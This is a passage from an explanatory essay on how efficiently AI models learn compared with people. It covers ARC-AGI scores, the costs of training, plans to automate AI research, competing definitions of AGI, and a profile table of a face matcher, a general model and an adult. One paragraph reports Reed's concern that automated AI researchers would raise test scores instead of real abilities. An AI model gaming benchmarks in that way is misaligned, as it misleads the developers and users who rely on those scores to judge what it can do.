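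Systems with suitable priors can solve some of the puzzles after relatively little training. In 2025 Keya Hu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology treated ARC-AGI-1 as an image-processing problem and scored 60.4% with vision networks trained only on puzzles of this kind. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules using hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle. That score is similar to third place in the 2025 competition, though the competition used private puzzles.

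Chollet answers that a fair comparison needs shared priors, and that core knowledge is a reasonable set because people have it and designers can give it to machines. But a machine that lacks these priors will still score badly, and the score alone can't show whether it learns slowly or started with the wrong assumptions. The foundation also argues that models can perceive the grids well enough, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with the right strategy. That is convincing for that game but is weak evidence about the others. In any case, the objection could only explain why machines scored below people, and the best models have caught up despite any advantage the games give human vision.

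### Slow learners that can do a great deal

The models of 2026 are strong evidence that language models can become very capable even though they need far more words than people do. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to convert an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In another project, Fable directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system.

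A model can score poorly on a test of learning and still achieve something major. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026), found it remarkable that a model could do such mathematics yet fail at games that people find fairly easy. The test setup partly explains the low score, and later models have closed most of the gap.

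The foundation explains this unevenness by arguing that today's models can automate a field if their training covers it well and software can check exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. Robot control fits the explanation less well. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026), Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots, and its skill extends to tasks it was never explicitly trained on.

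The foundation adds that human reasoning, unlike a model's, is not tied to knowledge of a field. This seems overstated, given how badly people played the disguised game. People's reasoning also depends on what they already know, though they probably need less prior knowledge than a model does.

### Why inefficient training can pay

A developer pays for training once, and every copy of the model can use the result. Suppose a company spends $50 million on experts and practice tasks to teach a model one skill. If customers use the skill a billion times, the training adds five cents to the cost of each use. A person's training can't be copied to other people. Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of someone who had to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, who would have little working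 life left and could work on only one project at a time, whereas a model that needs the same reading can work on millions of projects at once.

A skill that is rarely needed costs much more per use. If customers use the $50 million skill only 1,000 times, each use costs $50,000. Skills that soon go out of date are also expensive per use, because the developer has to pay again before enough people have used them. Another problem is that some of the most useful data is private. A hospital's records or a factory's unwritten routines may never reach the company that trains the model, although a new employee can learn the routines within weeks.

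Dupoux and colleagues argue that a larger training set can't solve this problem, because real life keeps producing new cases and changing the old ones. In-context learning helps, since a model can read this year's tax rules or a company's private manual before answering, but it helps less when nobody has written the knowledge down. Patel thinks that even software engineering involves enough unfamiliar problems that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than now. He also notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not made robots capable of complex, open-ended work.

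### Whether automated research could close the gap

AI companies hope that they won't have to teach every skill this way. According to Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, they plan to first automate AI research, which is largely programming and experiments, and then have the automated researchers find a way for models to learn from less data. He leaves open whether this can work. In the plan's favour, its early stages need only skills that models already learn well. A better training method would also be worth far more than the effort of finding it, because developers could apply it to every other skill.

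Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that the plan would quickly produce systems that are good at everything. He argues that the necessary data does not exist for most tasks, so a more efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. The internet holds a huge amount of actual code, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. A model can write a persuasive guide to the card game Dominion without being able to win. Reed also thinks researchers working only with computers would end up improving test scores instead of real abilities, and could not simulate customers whose preferences nobody yet knows.

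Reed is right that learning about customers or patients requires contact with them. But a shortage of existing data is a weaker objection to a fast learner, which can collect its own data as it works, just as new employees start with little or no experience of their workplace. Reed answers that developing such a learner would itself require a wide variety of real problems. Invented games may provide some of that variety, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores since his May essay suggests that learning in new situations can improve quickly. If companies trained on similar games, though, that rise is also what we would expect from his warning about test scores.

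### Scoring breadth or scoring learning

Disagreement about what counts as general intelligence is partly about whether to measure what a system can do now or how well it learns. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly by breadth, as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They took ten areas from a standard theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and speed, and gave each a weight of 10%. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, about 57%.

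"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten equally weighted areas of ability. A perfect face matcher would score well under 10%, because faces are only a small part of one area, visual processing. The scale is therefore a good safeguard against inferring general ability from parity on one task. Learning also counts for only part of the total. Storing new long-term memories is one of the ten areas, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored roughly zero on it. A model that was perfect in everything else would score 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues compare being unable to store new memories to amnesia.

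ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This can give very different results from a definition based on breadth, meaning the range of things a system can already do. A newborn baby would score almost nothing for breadth, yet it will learn to walk, talk and recognise its family within a few years. A model that could do every existing job but never learn a new one would score very well for breadth and badly for learning.

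In adults, broad ability and good learning usually go together, because people have to learn most of what they can do within one lifetime. Developers can give a model broad ability through more training than a person could fit into a lifetime, so its breadth is much weaker evidence of how quickly it learns. A single score combining breadth and learning speed would hide this difference. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The phrase suits a system with very uneven abilities, but a profile of those abilities can show where the system is strong and where it is weak.

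### A profile of three learners

The table compares a leading face matcher, a general model of late 2026 and an ordinary adult.

| | Face matcher | General model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Misses 0.14% of matches between visa and border photographs, with one false match per million different-person pairs | Proves major theorems; scores 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup | Wrong about 10 to 34% of pairs of strangers' faces, depending on the test; far better with friends |
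| Breadth | One task | Very wide but uneven, with physical work still among its weaker areas | Wide, including physical and social tasks, but expert in only a few fields |
| Data needed for something new | One photograph for a new face; a new network for a new kind of task | Instructions or a few examples for many tasks; work by hundreds of experts for some professional skills | From one example for a new word to about 20 hours of practice for driving |
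| Retention | Keeps a stored face until someone deletes it, but does not improve with use | Loses what it learned from its input unless software saves it or developers retrain the model | Often lasts for years, with some forgetting |

How much the general model retains depends heavily on the software around it. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for a paper in the 2026 ARC Prize with software that lets a model use code to search a full record of what it has seen and done.

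Suppose an airport wants to recognise a new employee at the staff entrance and to sort bags with a code that no other airport uses. The face matcher is best at the entrance because it needs only one photograph, and the stored embedding will be as useful in six weeks as on the first day. However, the matcher can't learn the baggage code. The general model can read the manual and apply the code within seconds, perhaps more reliably than a new clerk, but it doesn't retain the code and has to read the manual again the next morning.

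If the airport changes the code without updating the manual, a clerk who notices bags going to the wrong place may work out the new rule and remember it. The model might infer the rule too, as it does with the rules of a game, but only if it receives data on where the bags end up, and it will lose the rule unless the software saves it. The clerk will make more mistakes than the face matcher when identifying strangers at the entrance, but within six weeks will recognise the new employee, even in a hat and poor light.
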